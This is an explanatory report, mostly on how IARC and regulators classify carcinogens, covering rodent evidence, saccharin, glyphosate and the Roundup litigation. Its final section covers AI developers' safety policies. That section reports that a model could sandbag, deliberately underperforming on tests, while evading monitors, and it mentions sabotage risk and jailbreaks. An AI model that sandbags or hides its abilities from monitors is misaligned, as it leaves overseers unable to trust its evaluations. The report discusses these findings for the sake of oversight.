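| Mesothelium (lining of the chest and abdomen) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Urothelium (lining of the urinary tract) | 10 | 7 | 7 | 70% |
| Respiratory system | 21 | 22 | 16 | 59% |
| Lymphoid and blood-forming tissues | 12 | 10 | 7 | 47% |
| Skin | 11 | 16 | 7 | 35% |
| Female breast and reproductive organs | 8 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
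| Liver, pancreas and gall bladder | 8 | 14 | 4 | 22% |
| Digestive tract | 6 | 6 | 2 | 20% |

The perfect score for the mesothelium is based on only two agents, asbestos and erionite, another mineral fibre. Liver cancer in rodents is a particularly poor guide to where cancer will occur in people. Benzidine and 2-naphthylamine, two chemicals associated with dye-making, cause liver cancer in rodents but cancer of the urinary tract in people. Krewski and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may still be the same in such cases.

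They also think their figures may understate the agreement. Many human studies look at only one or a few types of cancer, and the analysis counted an animal tumour site only if at least two adequate studies of the same species had found it. That rule excluded the cancer drug melphalan, although the tumours it causes in mice and in people would have matched.

Rodent tumours are therefore better evidence that an agent can cause cancer somewhere in the human body than that it causes a particular cancer. IARC uses them only for the broader claim, as it did with talc.

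### The dispute over high doses

In 1990 the biochemist Bruce Ames and Lois Gold argued that too many chemicals test positive as carcinogens in rodents because the doses are so high. About half of the chemicals tested had caused tumours in rats or mice, and the proportion was similar for chemicals that occur naturally in food. Ames and Gold doubted that half of all chemicals were dangerous to people. They proposed that a dose near the maximum an animal can tolerate often kills cells, and that the surrounding cells then divide to replace them. Each division can make a mutation permanent, so months of damage and repair can produce tumours even if the chemical does not harm DNA. At a dose too low to kill cells, the same chemical might not cause cancer.

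Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2022) build a classification scheme on a similar idea in *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity*. They call the rodent test "often not reliably predictive" of cancer in people and object to treating carcinogenicity as a fixed property of a chemical, since it also depends on the dose, the route of exposure and the species. Rodent carcinogens vary in potency by a factor of ten million, yet IARC's groups do not distinguish the strongest from the weakest. One of the paper's ten authors works for the pesticide manufacturer Syngenta, which has an interest in how regulators classify chemicals.

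The scheme classifies chemicals by how they cause tumours and at what dose. Some chemicals cause mutations directly, some speed up another part of tumour development, such as cell division, and some cause tumours only as a consequence of poisoning. Potency is high if effects begin below 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, and low if they begin above 100 milligrams. A high-potency chemical that causes mutations goes in category A, which calls for strict controls. A chemical of medium or low potency that works only through poisoning goes in category C, where regulators would set a safe limit as they do for other toxic effects.

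One reply to the high-dose objection is that, at lower doses, researchers would need many thousands of animals to detect some effects that matter in a large population. Suppose a chemical, at the dose people receive, gives a tumour to one animal in a hundred. A group of 50 animals would contain no such tumour about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), and one or two tumours would be hard to tell from chance. The same rate among ten million people would mean 100,000 cancers.

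The finding that half of all tested chemicals cause tumours is also weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers often chose chemicals they already suspected rather than a random sample. This objection applies less to the natural chemicals in food, many of which nobody had particular reason to suspect.

The objection is also stronger for some chemicals than others. Aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce on nuts and grain, damages DNA directly and causes tumours at doses as low as 50 micrograms per kilogram. Doe and colleagues put it in their strictest category. Their criticism is strongest for chemicals that do not damage DNA, cause tumours only at the highest dose and visibly injure the organ where the tumours appear.

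High doses are also a bigger problem for estimating risk than for identifying a hazard, since a high-dose experiment can still show that an agent can cause cancer in rodents. But if the tumours require a level of poisoning that no person would experience, calling the agent a human hazard is of little practical use. Researchers can investigate whether this is so for a particular chemical by studying how it causes the tumours.

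### Saccharin and d-limonene

In the 1970s, researchers found bladder tumours in rats, mainly males, that ate large amounts of the artificial sweetener saccharin. Sodium saccharin made up around 5% or more of their diet, often from before birth. Studies of people who used the sweetener, including people with diabetes, showed no consistent increase in bladder cancer.

Later experiments showed that saccharin's sodium salt affected the rat bladder but its acid form did not, even though both delivered saccharin to the urine. High doses of other sodium salts, including a form of vitamin C, had similar effects on rats, so the cause seemed to be a change in the urine and not the saccharin molecule itself. High doses of sodium saccharin cause a gritty solid containing calcium phosphate to form in rat urine. The grit injures the bladder lining, which keeps regrowing, and tumours eventually develop.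 Rat urine is much more concentrated than human urine and contains more protein, which helps the solid to form. In 1999 IARC moved saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3.

The other well-known case is d-limonene, which gives orange peel much of its smell. In a two-year study it caused kidney tumours in male rats, but not in female rats or in mice of either sex. Researchers traced the difference to alpha-2u-globulin, a protein that the livers of male rats produce in large amounts. A breakdown product of d-limonene attaches to this protein and makes it harder for the kidney to digest. The protein then builds up in kidney cells and kills them, and the tissue repeatedly regrows.

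Researchers tested this explanation in a strain of rat whose males do not make the protein. When given d-limonene, these rats did not develop the kidney damage or early growths seen in ordinary males. People do not make the protein either. In 1999 IARC concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to humans and kept d-limonene in Group 3, despite the tumours.

These cases show that rodent tests can produce false positives, but not how often they do. They also support Ames and Gold's idea that damage and regrowth can cause tumours. Clearing each substance took years of experiments, which researchers had a strong reason to do for a popular sweetener and a common food flavouring. An obscure industrial chemical with a similar false positive may stay in Group 2B because nobody has investigated it.

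### What happened to earlier classifications?

Later human studies offer another check on the animal evidence. In 1983, experts at a workshop in Oxford discussed ten agents that had sufficient evidence in animals but unconvincing evidence in people. For most of them, the experts expected the human evidence to remain inadequate or to suggest that the agent did not cause cancer. According to IARC, human studies have since provided sufficient evidence for three of the ten (beryllium, formaldehyde and oral contraceptives) and limited evidence for four more, including the pesticide DDT and hairdressers' exposure to dyes.

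This comes closer to a real test of prediction than the Group 1 counts do, because the animal results came first. Human studies have confirmed a cancer hazard for at least three of the ten agents, and another four are still suspected. The other three could be false positives, or they could be carcinogens that human studies have not yet been able to detect. Ten agents are too few for a reliable estimate, and the workshop did not choose them at random.

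IARC's analysis also shows that, over the programme's history, agents with limited human evidence have moved up a grade more often than down as better studies appeared. Arsenic, dioxin, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) and the solvent trichloroethylene all went from limited to sufficient. Agents have also been much more likely to rise from inadequate to limited than to fall from limited to inadequate, as coffee did.

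The analysis does not count how many Group 2A agents later moved to Group 1 or to a lower group, so it gives no success rate for the classification. Confirmation can take decades. According to Krewski and colleagues, IARC evaluated trichloroethylene in 1979, 1987 and 1995, then placed it in Group 1 in 2012 after new data on kidney cancer. IARC downgraded the human evidence for acrylonitrile from limited to inadequate in 1998, then raised it to sufficient in 2024. It moved acrylonitrile directly from Group 2B to Group 1, according to AIHA (2025), an American association for workplace health professionals.

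IARC suggests that agents tend to move up because many flaws in human studies hide real effects. For example, if researchers cannot tell which workers were heavily exposed, they mix exposed and unexposed people in both groups, which shrinks the difference in cancer rates until better studies reveal the link. Another possible reason is that IARC re-evaluates agents when there is important new evidence, and scientists may be more likely to keep studying agents that look dangerous. An agent with a false-positive result in animals and little human research could therefore keep its classification.

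Group 1 has been stable. When Working Groups reviewed more than 100 Group 1 agents for a volume published in 2012, they confirmed all but one, a type of human papillomavirus. Since then IARC has added 24 agents. *Progress in identifying the preventable causes of human cancer* (Schubauer-Berigan, Madia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 had sufficient evidence of cancer in people. The exceptions were PFOA, one of the "forever chemicals", and a group of PCBs that act like dioxin. Nearly all Group 1 agents also have sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence or both.

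This record supports IARC's judgement about human studies more than it supports animal tests. It shows that strong human evidence and biological evidence usually agree, but it leaves out agents that tested positive in animals and have not reached Group 1. Some of these may still reach it, since IARC says the evidence has strengthened for several Group 2A agents due for evaluation between 2025 and 2029.

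Critics have argued that IARC's way of judging human studies produces many false positives. More than 100 scientists, many of whom had served on Working Groups, rejected this criticism in a commentary by Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), *IARC Monographs*. The head of the Monographs programme also wrote IARC's analysis of its record, with one co-author. These people know the process well but are not independent judges of it. The stability of Group 1 is better evidence than their assurances, although the groups that confirmed the earlier decisions worked for the same programme under similar rules.

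### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses illustrative numbers to show the effect of an unknown false-positive rate. IARC attaches no probabilities to its groups, and nobody has measured most of the quantities involved.

Suppose that 10% of the chemicals under consideration cause cancer in people, and that an animal test is positive for 95% of those that do and 40% of those that do not. Out of 1,000 chemicals, 100 are human carcinogens, and 95 of them test positive. The other 900 produce 360 false positives. Since 95 of the 455 positive results are correct, a chemical that tests positive has about a 21% chance of causing cancer in people, which is only about double the original 10% despite the test's high sensitivity.

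Now add some human evidence. Suppose that an association like the one observed is four times as likely if the chemical causes cancer as if it does not. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio of 4. The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

- The starting probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111.
- The positive animal test has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or 2.375, which raises the odds to 0.264, a probability of 21%.
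- The human evidence multiplies the odds by 4, to 1.056, a probability of about 51%.
- The human evidence without the animal test would raise the odds from 0.111 to 0.444, a probability of 31%.

In this example neither kind of evidence makes it likely that the chemical causes cancer, but together they make it slightly more likely than not. This is the basic argument for placing an agent in a higher group when it has both. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

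| False-positive rate of the animal test | Probability after the animal test | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 81% |
| 40% | 21% | 51% |
| 70% | 13% | 38% |

The middle value is a guess informed by tests of 297 chemicals in both rats and mice. Of these, 123 (41%) caused tumours in at least one species. If few of the 297 cause cancer in people, the false-positive rate for that set must be close to 40%. IARC's standard for sufficient evidence is often stricter than one positive result, so the rate under that standard should be lower.

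The 10% starting probability is also uncertain, and may be too low, because IARC selects agents that already arouse some suspicion (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004, *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation*). But if that suspicion comes from the animal tests, raising the starting probability would count those tests twice, first in the starting probability and again as new evidence.

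On these assumptions, a negative animal test would be more informative than a positive one. Only 5% of human carcinogens would test negative, compared with 60% of other chemicals, so a negative result would cut the probability that a chemical causes cancer in people from 10% to about 1%. But IARC's table puts an agent in the same group whether its animal tests were negative or never done.

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios also assumes that the animal and human results are independent, both among chemicals that cause cancer in people and among those that don't. For example, if a chemical doesn't cause cancer in people, a false alarm in rats must not make a false alarm in human studies more likely. IARC's procedure helps by having separate subgroups grade the two kinds of evidence. But the assumption can still fail if positive animal tests lead researchers to do more human studies and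 publish any associations they find, including chance ones. The animal result would then add less to the human evidence than the calculation implies, and the combined probability would be below 51%.

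## How does a cancer classification become a restriction?

A company can keep selling an agent that IARC calls "probably carcinogenic" unless a law or a regulator stops it. IARC has no mandate to make policy, according to its *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), so the consequences of a classification depend on the country and the product, and range from none to a ban.

### Laws that attach consequences to a hazard

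The Delaney Clause, the 1958 US ban on food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, is the simplest case. The FDA can decide that an additive causes cancer without a classification from IARC.

The Delaney Clause applies however small the risk is. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two cosmetic dyes, which fell under a matching clause for colourings, because it considered the danger trivial. It put the lifetime cancer risk from one of them, Orange No. 17, at no more than one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the food colouring Red No. 3 because it caused tumours in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in people. The Delaney Clause has no equivalent to the IARC rule that lets a Working Group disregard such tumours.

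Congress has sometimes loosened these restrictions. When the FDA proposed to ban saccharin in 1977, Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, relies directly on IARC. The state must publish a list of chemicals that cause cancer, including agents in IARC's Groups 1 and 2A and those in Group 2B with sufficient animal evidence. A listed chemical stays legal, but a business with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to it. The hazard finding triggers this duty, but a business is exempt if it can show that the risk is low enough, meaning that the exposure would cause no more than one extra cancer among 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. Because private citizens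 can sue over a missing warning and keep a quarter of any penalty, many businesses find it cheaper to post the warning than to measure the exposure.

The European Union sorts carcinogens into Category 1A (known), 1B (presumed) and 2 (suspected). Under its 2009 pesticide regulation, it does not approve an active ingredient in Category 1A or 1B unless people's exposure to it is negligible. In *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded* (2016), Boobis, Cohen and colleagues object that manufacturers must still submit a full risk assessment, which this rule can make irrelevant. Doe and colleagues note that classifying other chemicals as carcinogens makes them "substances of very high concern", which can lead to a ban or compulsory substitution. They warn that the replacement may be less studied and turn out to be worse.

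### How much evidence does each scheme require?

The US National Toxicology Program's Report on Carcinogens has a category, "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen", that sounds much like Group 2A. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists the criteria in *Appendix F to §1910.1200* (2026), its guidance on classifying chemicals. Either limited human evidence or sufficient animal evidence is enough for a listing, whereas IARC generally requires both for Group 2A unless there is strong mechanistic evidence.

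The EU takes its definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence from IARC but combines the two kinds of evidence differently. Under REACHOnline's *Classification criteria for substances*, sufficient animal evidence can support Category 1B without any human studies, while limited human evidence without supporting animal evidence normally leads only to Category 2. The EU thus gives sufficient animal evidence more weight than limited human evidence, whereas IARC puts an agent with either one alone in Group 2B.

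The table shows the usual results when the mechanistic evidence does not change the outcome.

| Evidence | IARC | EU | US Report on Carcinogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited in humans, sufficient in animals | 2A | 1B | Reasonably anticipated |
| Inadequate in humans, sufficient in animals | 2B | 1B | Reasonably anticipated |
| Limited in humans, limited in animals | 2B | 2, or 1B case by case | Reasonably anticipated |
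| Limited in humans, inadequate in animals | 2B | 2 | Reasonably anticipated |
| Inadequate in humans, limited in animals | 3 | 2 | Not normally listed |

The EU can classify a substance on animal evidence alone in a category that carries some of its most severe consequences. The Report on Carcinogens requires equally little evidence, but listing a substance there does not ban it. A low evidence threshold does less damage when a false positive leads only to a label or further study.

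Translating a class from one scheme into another can also change the result. OSHA's guidance includes a table of approximate equivalents that pairs IARC's Group 2A with Category 1B, and Group 2B with Category 2. Quinoline, the chemical that caused rare tumours in both mice and rats but had no human data, is in Group 2B, which the table converts to Category 2. But the same guidance says that a chemical with positive results in two species should provisionally go in Category 1B, so a regulator who converted IARC's label would classify quinoline differently from one who assessed the evidence.

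### Separating the science from the decision

The National Research Council's 1983 Red Book separated assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. Otherwise, an official who already wanted to ban or approve a chemical could choose the scientific assumptions that supported that decision.

Congress wanted to know whether a separate institution should do the scientific assessments for all the regulators. The Red Book advised against it. It recommended that agencies keep doing their own assessments, but write them down before making a decision and follow common guidelines on the main assumptions. Officials would then choose what to do, taking account of costs, alternatives and the law. The Delaney Clause removes that choice once the FDA finds that an additive causes cancer.

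Under the latest version of the arrangement between IARC and the World Health Organization (WHO), IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), IARC identifies hazards, while WHO headquarters analyses risk in specific situations and advises on managing it. Before IARC announces which agents it will evaluate, WHO has three weeks to comment. WHO can ask IARC to drop an agent if it has recently assessed the risk, or soon will, and believes that IARC's evaluation would add nothing. IARC's director makes the final choice. WHO may also comment on press releases, but not on the scientific summary of an evaluation.

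IARC's member states discussed the procedure in May 2026. IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026) record Japan's observation that IARC and WHO's food experts may reach different conclusions about a food ingredient, because IARC considers every route of exposure and the food experts consider only diet. The United States was not prepared to adopt the procedure and asked for another year. It objected to duplicate reviews and worried that the public might mistake IARC's announcements for statements about risk. Belgium supported the procedure but warned that closer coordination should not limit IARC's freedom to report its findings. Without a consensus, the Governing Council took note of the progress instead of endorsing the text.

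The artificial sweetener aspartame is an example of this division. In July 2023 IARC placed it in Group 2B on limited evidence that it causes liver cancer in people. On the same day, a joint expert committee of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult this is 2,800 milligrams, or between nine and 14 cans of a diet drink with 200 to 300 milligrams in each. The two conclusions are compatible. IARC found some evidence that aspartame could cause cancer, but the committee found no convincing evidence that it endangers people who stay within the limit.

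### Glyphosate

The dispute over glyphosate has been much longer and more expensive. Monsanto began selling glyphosate as the weedkiller Roundup in 1974. In March 2015 an IARC Working Group placed it in Group 2A, citing limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence.

The human evidence concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Case–control studies in the United States, Canada and Sweden had found an association with glyphosate, but a large cohort study of American pesticide users had not. The Working Group's animal evidence included tumours of the kidney and blood vessels in male mice. Mechanistic studies suggested that glyphosate can damage genetic material and cause oxidative stress.

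Regulators disagreed with IARC about glyphosate. Boobis and colleagues recount that in November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) called it "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". In 2016 the joint WHO and Food and Agriculture Organization panel on pesticide residues found that glyphosate in food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer at the doses relevant to its risk assessment. Regulators in Canada, Australia and Japan have reached similar conclusions (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

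A common explanation is that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk. This fits the residues panel, which looked only at diet, and partly fits the EPA. It does not explain EFSA's conclusion, which was about hazard and used definitions of evidence taken from IARC. EFSA and IARC disagreed about the evidence itself, for several reasons:

- IARC relied on studies that the public can examine, while regulators also used unpublished studies from manufacturers.
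- IARC considered research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while the EU review concentrated on pure glyphosate.
- IARC gave weight to tumour rates that rose with the dose. EFSA discounted several of these results because other studies did not repeat them, or because the rates were within the range seen in untreated animals from earlier experiments.

As with styrene, the disagreement over mouse tumours might not affect glyphosate's class today, because the human and mechanistic evidence would be enough for Group 2A. Critics would also have to weaken one of those two lines of evidence to move it lower. A 2018 update of the American cohort of more than 54,000 pesticide applicators again found no overall association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but IARC has not re-evaluated glyphosate since 2015.

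Both sides have interests in the outcome. Scientists led by Christopher Portier criticised EFSA for relying too heavily on unpublished industry studies. Portier had attended the IARC meeting as an invited specialist and later served as a paid expert for people suing Monsanto. Boobis and colleagues reply that the law requires manufacturers to supply these studies, laboratories conduct them to formal quality standards, and regulators can see the raw data. But Monsanto also influenced the published literature. *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review* (McKinnon, 2026) reports that a journal retracted a 25-year-old paper that had found glyphosate safe, after evidence emerged that it was ghostwritten.

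Regulators have continued to review glyphosate. In June 2022 a US appeals court threw out the human health part of the EPA's interim decision on the chemical. The court found the cancer analysis flawed, according to the farming news site AgWeb, and the agency then withdrew the whole decision. In August 2026 the EPA (2026) said it expected to complete a new risk assessment late in the year. In the EU, a committee of the European Chemicals Agency reconsidered glyphosate after the Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a new rat study. Food Safety Magazine reports that on 8 September 2026 the committee again decided not to classify it as a carcinogen.

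### The Roundup lawsuits

Some countries banned glyphosate after IARC's report, according to the ABA Journal, and more than 100,000 Americans with cancer, or their families, sued Monsanto for failing to warn them. IARC's classification also led California to add glyphosate to its Proposition 65 list in 2017. The main practical consequence of the listing was a required cancer warning, but a federal appeals court blocked that requirement in 2023. It held that forcing companies to print a warning based on such disputed evidence would violate their right to free speech.

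IARC's classification could not decide the individual lawsuits either, because a plaintiff has to persuade a court that glyphosate caused their own cancer, not just that it can cause cancer. Only a couple of dozen cases reached juries, with mixed results. One jury in Georgia awarded $2.1 billion. Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that Roundup causes cancer but has settled most of the claims. In 2020 it paid more than $10 billion to settle about 180,000 claims, according to Inside Climate News' *Supreme Court Delivers a Victory for Pesticide Companies*.

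The Supreme Court removed the plaintiffs' main argument on 25 June 2026. John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, had won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. Federal law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Hjelmaas explains the Court's reasoning in three steps:

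1. A duty to warn under state law counts as a labelling requirement.
2. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not change the label without the agency's permission.
3. A state verdict that required such a warning would therefore add to the federal requirements, which the law forbids.

The vote was seven to two. In dissent, Justice Jackson argued that the relevant federal requirement is the general ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and that the EPA's approval of a label does not settle whether it complies. In her view, Missouri's duty to warn matched that ban and so added nothing to it. The majority relied on the legal force that federal law gives the EPA's decision, so it did not have to decide whether IARC or the EPA was right about cancer.

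Other kinds of claim remain possible, but in October 2026 a Missouri jury sided with Bayer in a case over alleged defective design, negligence and fraud. On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion, to be paid over up to 21 years. Lieb (2026), in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*, reports that average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used the product, their age at diagnosis and how severe their illness is. The settlement also covers people who used Roundup before February 2026 and fall ill later. One lawyer objected that it binds these people for decades, with no chance of punitive damages, while the product stays on the market. The decision could still be appealed.

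The lawsuits have changed the product more than US regulation has. Bayer removed glyphosate from the Roundup it makes for American homes and gardens, and considered withdrawing it from American farming. President Trump, by contrast, signed an order to increase domestic production of glyphosate, according to NPR's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026).

### Is hazard-based classification outmoded?

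Boobis and colleagues say that schemes like IARC's were devised before so many chemicals had tested positive in rodents, when scientists expected to find a small number of carcinogens that society could then eliminate. They object that Group 1 contains both processed meat and sulphur mustard, a chemical weapon. They also blame such schemes for health scares, the loss of useful products and wasted research. For example, researchers have published more than 90 papers on chloroform and cancer since a positive rodent study in 1976.

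They prefer the approaches of some regulators. The EPA can describe a chemical as likely to cause cancer above a certain dose but not below it, or by one route of exposure but not another. A British advisory committee recommends keeping exposure to DNA-damaging carcinogens as low as reasonably possible, but accepts safe limits for many other carcinogens. Both approaches give a regulator more information than a single label does, but they need data that may not exist for an obscure chemical.

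Some of the criticism goes too far. Boobis and colleagues note that about 60% of medicines tested in rodents gave positive results, yet regulators consider them safe for patients. But regulators approve a medicine when its benefits outweigh its risks, so approval does not show that the rodent result was false. IARC does not rank agents by potency, so the comparison between processed meat and sulphur mustard does not show that either is in the wrong group.

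Pearce, Blair and colleagues published their defence of IARC in 2015, a year before Boobis and colleagues' attack, in reply to other critics who had questioned how Working Groups judge human studies. They argue that IARC's procedures give a balanced account of the evidence, and that disagreement from some scientists does not prove that the process has failed. This defends the quality of IARC's verdicts. Boobis and colleagues, however, mainly attack what those verdicts leave out and how laws use them, and even a sound verdict can be a bad basis for an automatic ban.

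The same ten people, including the Syngenta employee, wrote both the attack and the later scheme by Doe and colleagues. Nine of them have served with the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body funded heavily by industry. Several have also worked for regulators whose methods they recommend, and two have served with IARC. The ten report no specific funding for the attack. Many of IARC's defenders had served on its Working Groups, and Aaron Blair, second author of the defence, chaired the one on glyphosate.

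The complaint about automatic consequences applies better to the Delaney Clause and the EU's pesticide cut-off than to IARC, which leaves decisions about restrictions to others. Boobis and colleagues accept that a hazard classification could still be useful as an early warning, if it came quickly and regulators treated it as preliminary. IARC classified glyphosate more than 40 years after the product went on sale, when regulators had already assessed it several times.

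## How do capability tests lead to restrictions on AI models?

When test results lead to limits on an AI model, the developer has usually imposed them under a policy it wrote itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the policies connect tests to restrictions in a similar way.

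### From a threat to a restriction

OpenAI's rules for biological weapons, set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), go through six steps:

1. Threat model: OpenAI works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One scenario is a terrorist group that uses a model to make a known biological weapon.
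2. Capability threshold: a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021.
3. Proxy tasks: tests cover five stages of an attack, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. They check, for example, whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures.
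4. Safety margin: OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.
5. Judgement: OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached the threshold. A group of company leaders then considers the scores together with other evidence, such as the quality of the tests, and can ask for deeper studies by outside experts.
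6. Restriction: a model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse before release, and OpenAI must also protect it from theft while developing it.

The baseline in the second step is fixed at 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the best tools already available, including other AI models, a series of small improvements could make weapons much easier to build without any single model crossing the threshold.

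Developers have found the safety margin hard to quantify. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer meant to ensure that its tests would give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer.

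### When tests cannot rule out danger

A very low score can show that a model has not crossed a capability threshold, but a high score on proxy tasks does not prove that the model has crossed it. A policy therefore needs a rule for what to do when the tests are inconclusive, as they are for many of the most capable models.

In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring its staff to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. Without that case, stronger protections applied to the model. Under such a rule, a company with poor tests will restrict more models than a company with good tests, because it can clear fewer of them. A better test could also later justify lifting the restriction on a model that has not changed.

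"Cannot rule out" can describe a model that has probably crossed a threshold or one that probably hasn't, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attaches a probability to the phrase. IARC uses similar words about limited human evidence, but it applies them to an association that researchers have already observed in people.

Failing to rule out a danger does not always lead to a restriction. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. But it found that threshold increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked. It supplemented them by publishing a detailed report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable.

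Low scores are also becoming less reassuring, because a model may deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that it tends to do this on its own. But if a model can hide its abilities, its developer needs more evidence than a low score to clear it.

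### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because it had not ruled out that the model was dangerous. This is one of the best-documented restrictions made for that reason. At the time, the company grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to all its earlier models, and ASL-3 was meant to withstand more sophisticated criminals and terrorists, though not the most capable states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

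The company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold for release under ASL-2. But it had improved on some proxy tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold or cross it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the evidence on Claude Opus 4:

- It did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring a virus.
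- Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it, a method called red-teaming, found its behaviour more concerning. Some outside testers reported that it was different in kind from any model they had tested before.
- It was better at using software tools and at carrying out long tasks by itself.

Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved less and did not approach the threshold. The tests therefore helped Anthropic decide which of its two new models needed stronger protections.

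Based on this evidence, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but it did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

The company also had reasons besides the test results for its decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to use the stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it could not yet say they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required and to learn from using them. Claude Opus 4 might therefore have received ASL-3 protections even with somewhat lower scores.

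The restrictions were narrow. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block certain harmful material. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. To train them, staff described forbidden uses, acceptable uses that were close to forbidden ones, and clearly harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each.

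Their main purpose was to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards. Experts had told Anthropic that a model would be most useful to a weapon-maker by helping repeatedly over a long project, so the company did not try to block every individual fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. It offered rewards to people who reported jailbreaks and planned to fix serious ones within days or weeks. Organisations it had vetted could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

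Anthropic also tightened the security of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Anthropic says it used more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, so that stealing the weights, which form a very large file, would take a long time.

Most users could continue as before, but the classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate questions and made the model more expensive to run. Anthropic allowed for a return to ASL-2 protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 had not reached the threshold.

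Anthropic has since made ASL-3 a lasting standard. In the July 2026 version of its policy, it promises to maintain or improve these protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A temporary restriction on one model is hard to lift in practice when later models are more capable.

### The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

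The three companies' current policies differ most in how much they fix in advance.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| How the company judges whether a model has reached a threshold | Written analysis of all the evidence, with no fixed tests | Preset test scores, then overall judgement | Early-warning tests, then a wider assessment |
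| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | A company governance body, under the 2025 rules |
| What follows | Protections that depend on the threshold | Safeguards before release, or during development at the highest level | Assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk |

Anthropic now has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that can help people with basic training make known weapons. The second covers models that can help a well-funded team develop new ones, and it applies when a model can replace the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit from. The other two concern AI systems that could sabotage important work and AI systems that could automate research.

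Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models, including whether it believes they have crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to risks other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve. Outside review is required only when the trust asks for it, or when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research.

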